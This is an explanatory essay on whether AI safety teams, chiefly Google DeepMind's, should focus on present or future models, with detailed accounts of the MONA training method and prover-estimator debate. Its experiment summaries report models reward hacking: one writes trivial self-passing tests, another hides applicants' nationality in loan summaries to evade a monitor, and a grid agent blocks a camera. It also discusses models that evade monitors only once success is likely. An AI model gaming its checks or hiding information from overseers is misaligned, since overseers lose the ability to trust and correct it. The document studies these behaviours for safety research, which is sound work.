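# Why focusing AI safety research on future, more capable systems can leave present-system opportunities neglected

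## The choice a lab's safety team faces

Safety teams at AI labs, the companies that build AI systems, try to keep those systems from causing serious harm. A team can study and improve the models its lab trains and releases today (present-system research), or it can choose projects by reasoning about much more capable systems (future-focused research). A future-focused team may miss useful work on current models, but the results of present-system research may stop holding once models get stronger.

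Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) has leaned towards future systems. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, written for job applicants, the team's leader, Rohin Shah, and his colleague Seb Farquhar acknowledged that this focus "has likely led us to be late on" valuable opportunities with present systems. Their one example is work inspired by the persona selection model, the hypothesis that a language model learns many characters early in training and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, define as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

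### What the hiring post claims

Farquhar and Shah list four ways they think ASAT differs from the safety teams at the rival labs Anthropic and OpenAI. ASAT builds technical tools that AI governance will need, though they say this is less than half of its work. It prefers producing evidence to advocacy, its projects feed into one overall plan, and it concentrates on much more capable future systems. Farquhar and Shah expect that much of the work on current AI will not carry over to the systems that pose significant risks, so they give conceptual arguments more weight in deciding what the team does. These arguments reason about how an AI system would behave, given its training, incentives and abilities, without an existing system to test.

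Farquhar and Shah's claim covers "much" of the work, not all of it, and the role of conceptual arguments is larger only relative to what they perceive at other labs. They describe a more typical target as a system with roughly human "raw intelligence" that dramatically accelerates progress through the other advantages of AI, such as speed. They don't mainly have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human.

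One of Farquhar and Shah's examples is honeypot evaluations, in which researchers place a model in a realistic situation where it could commit sabotage and watch whether it does. They do not expect these tests to matter much for current systems or for superintelligence, but they think the tests may matter for the systems in between. Their other two examples are MONA, a training method that removes the incentive for a certain kind of multi-step cheating, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge.

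The admission is weak evidence. It is a single sentence, qualified by "likely", and it doesn't call the focus a mistake. Farquhar and Shah give no dates, no list of projects that ASAT should have started sooner, and no estimate of the delay's effects. Team leaders seldom volunteer a fault to applicants, which counts in the admission's favour. But the candour also served a recruiting purpose, since Farquhar and Shah write that their main reason for describing the approach is to select candidates who are broadly enthusiastic about it.

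### How a model is made, and what it means to align one

The work a safety team can do with a present system depends on how the lab makes it. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights that together turn input text into a prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes language model development as a sequence of stages. In the first stage, developers collect and clean an enormous quantity of text and other data.

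The next stage is pretraining, in which developers give the network the beginning of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation, and have it predict what follows. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it slightly. This continues for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Predicting text can require considerable skill. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model needs the procedure for multiplication to continue a worked solution to "347 × 28" correctly, and that to continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it has to represent what each of them believes and wants. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but answers questions only in a rudimentary way.

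Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate examples of the responses they want. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, and developers reward the desirable ones and penalise the rest, which makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. The reward can be based on people's preferences or, for mathematics and computer code, on an automatic check of the answer. Developers typically alternate between these techniques and testing until the model meets their specification. They then combine it with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and answers, and keep updating the product once it is in use.

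A present-system researcher can intervene at any of these points by changing the data, the example responses, the reward or the filter, and can then test the resulting model. But the way models are made keeps changing. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from larger models and more computation in initial training. Findings about today's models therefore depend partly on how those models were made.

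Alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue what the people responsible for it intend, which is separate from making it capable. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shah for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours late in 2025, gave the example of an AI that runs a business and learns only from whether it made money. Such a system might learn that stealing makes more money than trading. It would be competent but misaligned, because the developers rewarded something they could measure that did not match what they wanted.

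In a case like that, a person who looks at what the AI did can see what went wrong. Shah, speaking for himself and not for Google, told Wiblin that he originally became concerned about misalignment because of arguments that superhuman models, by contrast, would be very hard to oversee. People would struggle to follow the models' arguments, or the models might think in some alien way that people could not monitor. He added that this was "basically not true of current AI systems".

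### One company, two safety teams

If the worst problems have not yet appeared in the product, a lab has a reason to separate the people who work on them from the people who look after the product. Google DeepMind divides the work this way. Its Gemini Safety team is accountable for the safety and fairness behaviour of the latest Gemini models, according to the job advertisement *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* (2026). Farquhar and Shah describe ASAT as concentrating on more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of Google DeepMind does.

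Before the next Gemini model is released, someone has to take responsibility for how it responds to requests for medical advice or for help with a weapon. Research on a danger that may be years away has no such deadline, and in a shared queue it would tend to be put off for work that has one. Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team often looks between three months and five years ahead, which covers many generations of models, but does not try to plan all the way to superintelligence.

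For years, ASAT deliberately avoided working on Gemini's current priorities because, according to Shah and Farquhar (2026) in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, they "consumed a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks". The team has since changed this policy.

The separation was never complete. In June 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) advertised a Gemini Safety job developing training methods that make Gemini models "deeply safe and aligned", in close partnership with the AGI safety team. Still, such a division can leave some work without an obvious owner. Research into what character a model takes on in training, and whether later models will keep it, may seem speculative to a team preparing a launch and too close to the product to a team planning five years ahead.

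### Engineering and Philosophy

The disagreement predates ASAT's post and extends beyond one company. In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt named the two ways of thinking behind it Engineering and Philosophy. People who take the Engineering approach start from existing and past systems, look for problems that are already serious or are minor but likely to get worse, and build up from there. People who take the Philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems. They are willing to use thought experiments that no current system could act out, such as Nick Bostrom's AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and they draw only on the general features of today's technology.

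Engineering and Philosophy researchers may use the same name for a problem and mean different things by it. Both accept that AI systems with the wrong objectives are a danger that is likely to grow, but Engineering researchers believe it because of cases like Facebook's recommendation algorithm, and Philosophy researchers because of arguments like those in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They also differ on robustness, the ability to cope with situations unlike the training data. Engineering researchers treat a self-driving car's errors as a central example. Philosophy researchers may expect more data to fix those errors, and worry more about situations for which humans could not supply training data even in principle. These differences lead to different experiments. Engineering researchers pick tasks that current systems do badly, giving more weight to those with large effects. Philosophy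 researchers pick tasks for some abstract property, such as whether they tend to lead a model to deceive by imitation, even if the problem isn't harming anyone yet.

Steinhardt came from the Engineering side and became dissatisfied with both. He concluded that most machine-learning researchers underrate Philosophy, because larger systems have repeatedly behaved in qualitatively new ways and so should be expected to fail in ways that no existing system does. He also thought that Philosophy's adherents underrate experiments, because findings from well-chosen ones generalise further than they think.

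ASAT combines the two approaches. Its choice of problems is closer to Philosophy, though its usual target, a fast system of about human intelligence, is well short of the limit Steinhardt had in mind. Its methods are often those of Engineering. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the MONA paper's main contribution was showing that a very old idea works in practice with existing language models. Future-focused research can therefore involve many experiments on present models, but the reason for running them is different. A team can work hard on today's models and still overlook an opportunity that does not follow from its arguments about the future.

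### Three meanings of "neglected"

Neglecting such an opportunity may mean only that one team started on it later than it could have, while people elsewhere were already working on it. Farquhar and Shah admit only to this kind of neglect. Other people were certainly thinking about personas. Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in February 2026, claimed no originality for the idea and cited discussions of it from 2022 onwards. What was lost through ASAT's delay is whatever the team would have added in the meantime with its access to Gemini and Google's computing power. That could be a lot, or very little if others were already finding the same things.

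"Neglected" can also mean that nobody did the work at all. Farquhar and Shah use it in roughly this way about their own research. They call ASAT's projects "somewhat more neglected in the research community" and think it plausible that much of this is work no one else would have done. If they are right, a future-focused team that moved its people to current models would have caught up on work that others were doing and left its own undone. But Farquhar and Shah are judging their own output, in a post that also had to persuade people to join them, and nobody can observe what other researchers would have done without ASAT.

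Some opportunities may also be lost for good if a team starts late. The clearest candidate is monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. As long as that text is readable and reflects how the model reached its answer, people and monitoring software can check it for signs of bad intent. Shah told 80,000 Hours that his median estimate was that this kind of monitoring would last four years. Shah and Farquhar give the legibility of the chain of thought as an example of path dependence, in which what happens to earlier systems affects the alignment of later ones. They also want to be ready in case near-future Gemini models drive AI research themselves. If a team postponed work on those models, they could already have helped build their successors by the time the team began. Neither Shah nor Farquhar has said that the late start on persona-inspired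 work permanently closed off any opportunity.

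## The case for working from arguments about future systems

ASAT's preference for conceptual arguments rests on a longer defence in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), which describes how Google DeepMind means to prevent severe harm from AGI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues begin by conceding that, for most risks of a new technology, developers should release it in stages and fix problems as they appear, and that precautions taken too early often backfire. Their example is airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

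This approach, which Shah and colleagues call "observe and mitigate", fails when a single incident could significantly harm humanity, because nobody can wait for the first such incident to learn from it. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. The permanent destruction of humanity plainly counts as significant harm, while a self-driving car's crash does not, because fatal crashes already happen regularly. Shah and colleagues leave it to society to draw the line between these two cases.

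But acting early means acting on little evidence. Research on a future problem may produce safeguards that turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, a term from the first International AI Safety Report. Their nuclear example makes the dilemma look easier to resolve than it is, because the physicists had well-tested equations for the reactions that worried them, and nobody has such equations for how a highly capable AI system will behave.

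### From assumptions to projects

In place of such a theory, Shah and colleagues state their assumptions about AI development and use them to choose projects. They see nothing that would stop AI progress at the level of the most capable people. In chess, the best program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, so the program should win 98.8% of the time. If general AI systems also surpass people, people will not be able to judge what those systems do without help. Shah and colleagues therefore prioritize amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, for example through debate.

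Shah and colleagues are also very unsure about timing. They think it plausible that by 2030 there will be AI that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A lab therefore needs safeguards it could put in place quickly at any point, so they concentrate on methods that fit into the way labs already train models. They leave out slower and more fundamental research, such as agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems). They also assume that today's technology will remain the dominant approach, and say that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a different one displaced it.

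The next assumption is that AI progress might accelerate sharply once AI systems do the research. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with a growth model from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of A is then

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

where θ is a constant, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra effort adds. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. Research effort is then c times A, and the equation becomes

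dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth is faster than exponential if the ratio λ/β is greater than 1, because the exponent on A is then also greater than 1. The best data come from computer chess, where the estimated ratio is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In computer vision and several other fields, the median estimates are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the need for experiments, which biases its growth estimates upward, and holds the number of computers fixed, which biases them downward.

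This is evidence that runaway growth is possible, which is all Shah and colleagues claim. That possibility may be enough to guide the choice of projects, because runaway growth would leave a team very little calendar time to notice a new problem and invent a solution. The team would have to prepare in advance and hand much of the remaining safety research to AI.

Their last assumption, approximate continuity, makes the task manageable. They expect general abilities to rise fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort, though not necessarily with time. The assumption allows for surprises that are rare, confined to a narrow ability, and too small to take a model from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one step. Their evidence is that large jumps are uncommon in the history of technology, and that scores on broad tests of AI have tended to climb without them. If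 this continues, researchers can test their methods on each generation of models and find flaws as they emerge, so they don't need a method that would work for an arbitrarily powerful system.

### How far ahead to look

Continuity also gives Shah and colleagues a reason to postpone work on some risks. For any risk, they write, a lab can start work now or wait until there is more evidence about the abilities behind it. Waiting helps because a safeguard is much easier to design once researchers know how the dangerous ability arises. The worry may also prove unfounded.

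They defer goal drift, in which a model reasons so powerfully while in use that it revises its own concepts, and its goals change with them. They also defer superintelligence and AI systems that edit their own weights. Their scope includes systems that automate AI research by working roughly as human researchers do, and models that use some concepts people do not easily understand. They rely on bootstrapping for anything further off, with an aligned AI system helping align its more capable successor. This requires a system that actually tries to do the job well. Monitoring and access controls might stop a misaligned system from causing a disaster, but they would not make it a trustworthy safety researcher.

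The writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised the plan's openness and accepted most of its assumptions, but in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* (2025) he called the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". He argued that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already looked like fairly discontinuous jumps from the outside, and he expected more once AI systems began to speed up AI research. He agreed that a lab should plan mostly for gradual progress, but he wanted at least a rough plan for a sudden leap, including who may stop the work and what happens next. He also suspected that Shah and colleagues were already wrong to think goal drift was a distant problem.

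Mowshowitz's other objection applies even if progress is smooth. A risk that everyone can see coming may still arrive faster than researchers can deal with it, so predictability is a poor reason to postpone long-term work. Shah and colleagues do say that slower research deserves investment, but not as a frontier company's main approach. Mowshowitz doubted that universities would take it up and thought Google was well placed to do it.

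The evidence dilemma does not settle this dispute. Nobody can wait for a disaster caused by superintelligence either, so the reasoning that leads Shah and colleagues to study systems beyond today's models also supports studying systems beyond the ones they chose. They stop there because of the continuity assumption and a practical judgement that research on abilities nobody can yet describe would mostly be wasted. Someone who puts less trust in continuity should look further ahead than ASAT does.

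### Why a result might not carry over

These points count against present-system research only if its results do not reliably hold for later models. One reason to doubt that they will is that people may be less able to judge what later models produce. Suppose a lab trains a model by having people rate its answers. As long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, training for high ratings also trains for good answers. Once the model can write a flawed answer that the raters mistake for a good one, the training rewards that too. An experiment in which people can check every answer cannot show whether the model has learned to give good answers or answers that raters think are good, because both lead to the same behaviour.

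Shah and colleagues illustrate the oversight problem with someone trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. AI had already surpassed its overseers in a few domains years ago. As general models surpass theirs on more tasks, researchers can study the problem directly on current systems, and this reason for distrusting their results gets weaker.

A current model may also behave well because it lacks the ability to do otherwise. A model that cannot plan and carry out sabotage will pass a test for it, whatever its tendencies. Developers can use this inability to argue that the model is safe to release. Shah and colleagues considered that argument appropriate for the models of early 2025 but warned that it might soon stop applying. A current model's inability is not evidence that the next model will be safe. Likewise, a training method may seem to have removed a dangerous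 tendency that the model never had.

Some behaviour appears only with scale. Steinhardt, who described the Engineering and Philosophy approaches, drew his evidence for this from the history of machine learning. In the GPT-3 family, the ability to translate after seeing a few examples rose from 5 to 25 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, between models with 100 million and 400 million parameters (weights). Nobody had trained the models for that ability. In 2021 experiments on small mathematical datasets, networks answered every training question correctly after 1,000 steps but almost no new ones. Their performance on new questions suddenly began to rise around step 100,000 and was nearly perfect by a million steps. A researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the networks could only memorise.

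One commenter objected that all of this was Engineering evidence, which showed that sudden changes are hard to predict but gave no reason to think that Philosophy predicts them better. Steinhardt answered that he considered neither approach superior and favoured a roughly even split between them when making predictions. He acknowledged that selection bias had probably affected his list of examples. The examples are also all gains in ability, so they do not show that honesty or obedience would break down as abruptly.

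Steinhardt's examples seem to conflict with approximate continuity, which ASAT's own plan depends on. Shah and colleagues believe that narrow abilities can jump while general ability improves smoothly, which would make the two compatible. Even if they are right, as Mowshowitz pointed out, smooth progress in ability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour when a new strategy becomes viable. A misaligned model that gradually got better at evading its monitors might not try to evade them until it was likely to succeed, in which case tests on every earlier version would have found no evasion.

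Such a run of good results could also do harm. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warn that safety techniques which work on present AI but fail on more powerful systems "could yield a false sense of security". They are warning against relying on a technique beyond the range in which anyone has tested it, not against present-system research. In the same passage they say that solutions to today's problems, such as the dangers of self-driving cars, could improve humanity's prospects if they generalise well, and that asking which techniques will generalise is an important source of research problems.

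### "Nearly no data"

Some researchers think that range is very small. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argues that the word "AI" covers both whatever today's training methods produce and the kind of system that people originally worried about. That second kind can model the world and plot to get what it wants, as humans can, but with far more processing power and alien values. Humans and some human organisations are the only known members of the broader class of systems that can model the world and plot in this way. If researchers look inside language models and find no hidden plotter, Ruthenis takes this to show that language models fall outside the class, not that its members are safe.

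Ruthenis also claims that the properties that make language models safe limit what they can do. On this view, they could grow a thousandfold and remain harmless, but they would never invent a new field of science. A lab that removed the limit on ability would also remove the safety, and might not notice. In Ruthenis's scenario, an optimistic researcher correctly concludes that current models are safe, then makes what seems a small change to the architecture to get past some limitation. The change invalidates the reasoning behind the conclusion, but the researcher keeps believing the conclusion. The false security that Critch and Krueger warn about could arise this way without anyone making an obvious mistake.

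One commenter replying to Ruthenis rejected the sharp division between AGI and everything else, and asked how much dangerous goal-directedness a system needs to reach a given level of ability. A system as useful as a language model might have turned out to need drives as strong as a chimpanzee's. By analogy, suppose people feared an alien invasion, and scientists captured an animal from the aliens' planet, as clever as a chimpanzee, and got it to follow instructions and summarise novels. That would be good news, though it would not settle whether the aliens were dangerous.

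Ruthenis answered that a tribe that raises a friendly puppy from a nearby city learns nothing about whether the city's rulers plan to wipe out the tribe. The commenter replied that language models, unlike a puppy, can do impressive intellectual work. They estimated that language models were evidence that AI could greatly speed up science without dangerous goal-directedness, with a strength of between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1. Someone who started at 50% would move to between 60% and 67%, a modest change but well above what "nearly no data" would justify.

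Other critics applied Ruthenis's standard of evidence to the argument itself. Predictions about AGI based on humans are also arguments by analogy, and a different analogy leads to a different prediction, since humans tend to care about other humans and have not destroyed the world. An analogy is useful evidence if the two cases share a mechanism that produces the outcome. Language models and their successors may well share a training process, but nobody has identified the mechanism that future AI would share with human schemers. Ruthenis replied that when a technology might kill everyone, its developers should have to show that it lacks the dangerous property. That reply supports caution about building AGI but has less bearing on which experiments are informative.

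In response, Ruthenis granted that the title might not have been the most accurate and that current models give some information about how training pressures work, but mostly stood by the thesis. A later reviewer also found the essay overstated, and noted that a system which learns to predict text written by agents could become something of an agent itself. The reviewer still defended the narrower claim that catastrophe becomes a serious possibility when an AI system has a complex goal, makes decisions in situations that nobody can simulate well in advance, and is capable enough for its mistakes to be catastrophic. No system at the time met all three conditions. Theories that predict disaster later therefore also predict roughly the good behaviour seen so far, so that behaviour cannot refute them.

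This narrower argument is more defensible than the original. Progress in language models since 2023 is strong evidence against the limit Ruthenis placed on what they can do. A defender could say that newer training methods, especially reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, have already moved models out of the safe class. But then experiments on current models would be experiments on the kind of system Ruthenis wanted people to worry about.

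### Products and superintelligence

More recently, *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) argued that researchers have made progress with current models, but not on the problem that matters most. It defines product alignment as getting AI systems to do approximately what people ask, and superintelligence alignment as knowing how to build minds that would still lead to a good outcome if they became far more capable than humans. According to the essay, labs favour product alignment because it suits their expertise in machine learning, gives quick feedback, makes money, and produces results that are easier for funders to evaluate.

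The author's main point is that a superhuman system that knew it was under study could violate all the usual assumptions behind experiments. Scientists normally assume that they can repeat an experiment, that the thing they are studying is not faking the data, and that the data are not designed to persuade them. With such a system, a failed experiment might also be the last. The author therefore wants a good deal of theory in place before anyone runs certain experiments.

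If each generation of AI builds the next, safeguards could also weaken at every handover, and the risk accumulates. Suppose, for illustration, that each handover independently has a 99% chance of preserving them. The chance that they are still intact after 100 handovers is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Testing the first model more thoroughly would do little to change that figure.

One commenter asked why anyone should expect decay, since the successors of a model that follows a set of principles might hold to those principles more and more firmly. The overall risk depends heavily on whether this happens. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with every handover, the chance of getting through all of them is about 98%. Another commenter proposed the terms "local alignment," for alignment that holds within a known range of conditions, and "asymptotic alignment," for when uncertainty about a system's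 alignment shrinks as the system does more work. They thought experiments might one day establish asymptotic alignment, but did not think current methods could do so reliably. Shah and colleagues need something close to asymptotic alignment for bootstrapping to work.

Critics also found the essay's standard too strict. Its author does not consider a model aligned in the original sense if someone can use it to write attacks that break other models' safeguards and enable dangerous research. But a researcher developing defences may need to write those same attacks, and a model cut off from the outside world cannot always tell who is asking. The author replied that keeping the world safe indefinitely requires systems that nobody can use to destroy it. A third participant doubted that preventing such misuse was the model's job, since society could also police dangerous AI development through surveillance,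 as it does with nuclear weapons. Someone else pointed out that Anthropic already trains its model Claude to refuse or redirect some requests rather than simply do what the user asks.

The essay gives a good reason not to count progress on products as progress on superintelligence. It does much less to show that present-system research is useless for the systems ASAT focuses on, which mostly have roughly human-level intelligence. The essay also allows that product-aligned AI might help with the harder problem.

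### Searching where the light is

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that so many researchers work on current models because the field rewards tractable problems, whether or not humanity's survival depends on solving them. He compares these researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers to the field. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check. After a few months she realises that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, produces some small but tangible results, and keeps both his enthusiasm and his funding. When many careers go this way, the field fills up with people like Bob. Wentworth thinks that labs select ideas in a similar way, since a chief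 executive who wants to race to AGI will adopt whichever safety thinker's theory seems to permit it. Individual researchers also turn away from hard problems when they see no way to begin, then choose easier ones and justify the choice afterwards.

These mechanisms are plausible, but they only explain how a field could go wrong. Wentworth assumes that this one has, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and acknowledges that the easy problems might still be the right ones under his selection model. His example is also awkward for ASAT. Farquhar and Shah count debate among their work for future systems, but Wentworth uses it to illustrate searching under the streetlight, so choosing a problem by conceptual argument evidently doesn't prevent that criticism.

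One reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation, because a problem's importance matters little if nobody can make progress on it. Another critic said that theoretical objections had not ruled out debate or work on latent knowledge, and that researchers too often give up at the first apparent obstacle. A commenter compared Wentworth to the language researchers who used to dismiss neural networks as surface pattern-matching with no bearing on real understanding. Many academics ignored GPT-2, which turned out to be a step towards far more capable systems.

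Wentworth agreed that progress on a hard problem does not have to look like a direct attack on it. His test was whether a piece of work would still be relevant once the rest of the problem had been solved and many other things had changed, and he thought most work on current models failed it. He made an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, even though researchers do much of that work on present models. He said interpretability might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

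The most serious complaint from Wentworth's critics was that someone who reasons for years about systems that don't exist can go badly wrong without getting the feedback that would show it. His proposal to recruit people with the technical skill of a physics postdoc does not change that. Shah and colleagues reduce this danger by favouring methods they can try on the models they already have.

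## What future-focused research has produced: MONA and debate

MONA and debate are both methods of this kind, and Google DeepMind has tried both on existing language models. Both address the problem of training a model that is better at its task than its overseer, the person or system that supplies the reward. Debate helps the overseer, while MONA removes the model's incentive to learn plans the overseer cannot follow.

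### Tricks that take more than one step

A model is reward hacking when it scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Labs mostly respond by changing the reward after someone notices the bad behaviour. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that is meant to work even if nobody notices. It mainly addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn a reward that none would earn alone. Each step may look harmless, and an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

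Ordinary RL can teach such tricks because it credits an action with the rewards that come after it. At step i, in situation s_i, it trains the model to choose the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ_{j>i} γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) ]

where r is the reward, E is an average over what might happen next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives distant rewards less weight. The sum over later steps makes the model plan ahead. It also pays the model for setting up a trick now that succeeds later.

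MONA drops the sum and trains the model to maximise

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The model can still learn long plans, provided the overseer understands how each step helps. If the first step of a trick looks useless to the overseer, it earns no approval, and the trick's later success cannot make up for that.

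### Marking one's own homework

In one of the MONA experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, each pairing an input with an expected output. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The first model then wrote a program. Its reward was mainly the share of its own tests that the program passed, and the score for the tests counted a tenth as much.

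Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn the full reward of 0.1 for correctness, and the program then earns 0.7 for passing 70% of the thorough tests or 1 for passing all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary RL, the totals are 0.8 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, only the 0.1 for correctness counts when the model learns to write tests, so trivial tests earn no more than thorough ones.

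One problem asked for a sorted list of numbers. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both the input and the correct output, and a program that returned whatever list it received. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The setup was somewhat artificial, since Gemini was already good at these problems and the researchers had to tell it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

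In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality covertly through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

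This finding applies to present systems as well as future ones, because a small model from 2024 learned to pass hidden information to itself in ordinary training. But the monitor may have contributed little to this behavior. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden signal. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

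### What MONA costs

In these two tasks, the reward that MONA gave up was mostly for cheating. But MONA also gives up legitimate reward when a good plan looks bad to the overseer. In 2016, AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

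In theory, an overseer with perfect foresight would remove this disadvantage, and MONA would find the best strategy. A real overseer has to judge plans without seeing how they turn out. When approval instead depended on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from each loan summary, the cheating came back. MONA therefore cannot use actual outcomes, which are often the easiest evidence for a developer to get.

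In the third MONA experiment, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated from the published data that agents cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary RL and never under MONA with an ideal overseer. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best of these agents also never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. The lack of cheating is not very reassuring, because an agent that mostly fails at its task has few chances to cheat. The low success rate is also weak evidence against MONA, because Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiments used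 about a million.

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. It also does not guarantee that a model will avoid multi-step tricks, since it only removes the reward for them. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model that developers have given a "character" might pursue such tricks for reasons of its own. MONA therefore leaves open whether a model's character would lead it to pursue them, a question that persona-inspired work tries to answer.

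### Why two AIs might be easier to judge than one

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. The hope is that people can recognise a flaw that someone shows them, even if they could never have found it themselves. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI objects that one function gives the wrong result. The two argue until the dispute depends on which version of a software library is in use, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the code.

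The original theory showed that a judge could settle very hard problems this way, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when debaters lack that power. Suppose x is the product of two enormous prime numbers, and a dishonest debater claims that x itself is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows x is not prime. The dishonest debater divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor of x. At least one of these claims must be false, but finding it requires factoring x, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The honest debater loses because it cannot identify a false claim, even though it knows the argument is wrong.

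An earlier remedy, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debater to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. This prevents the trick but loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

### Asking for probabilities instead

Prover-estimator debate changes who has to find the error. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that subclaim, with the prover breaking it down further, until it reaches a question that a person can answer. In each round, the prover's reward is proportional to

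d × (z − p)

where p is the estimator's probability, z is 1 if the subclaim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, and d is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the final round, z comes from human judgement. Before that, it comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so the prover gains by exposing inconsistencies.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Because the prover's obfuscation also keeps it from finding the false subclaim, whichever one it picks is probably true. The estimate is then off by only 0.1, so the prover has little to gain. If it uses the same tactic in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01.

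Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, and that for any dishonest prover, some estimator wins on average with computing effort comparable to the prover's. The first guarantee requires a prover that can answer every subclaim that might come up and a stable argument, one whose conclusion is not too sensitive to errors in its subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

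One example is the claim that most published studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be mistaken to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one mistaken supporting study is enough, and ρ is 50. The protocol rejects a true claim when the prover cannot find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it reduces usefulness but not safety.

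The theorem also requires each step to have only a few subclaims, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number, and it requires training to reach the equilibrium that the theory describes. It treats the human answer at the end as correct by definition. An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem until three people who later became authors found and fixed it. Theoretical work does get some feedback without future systems to test it on, because other people can check the proofs.

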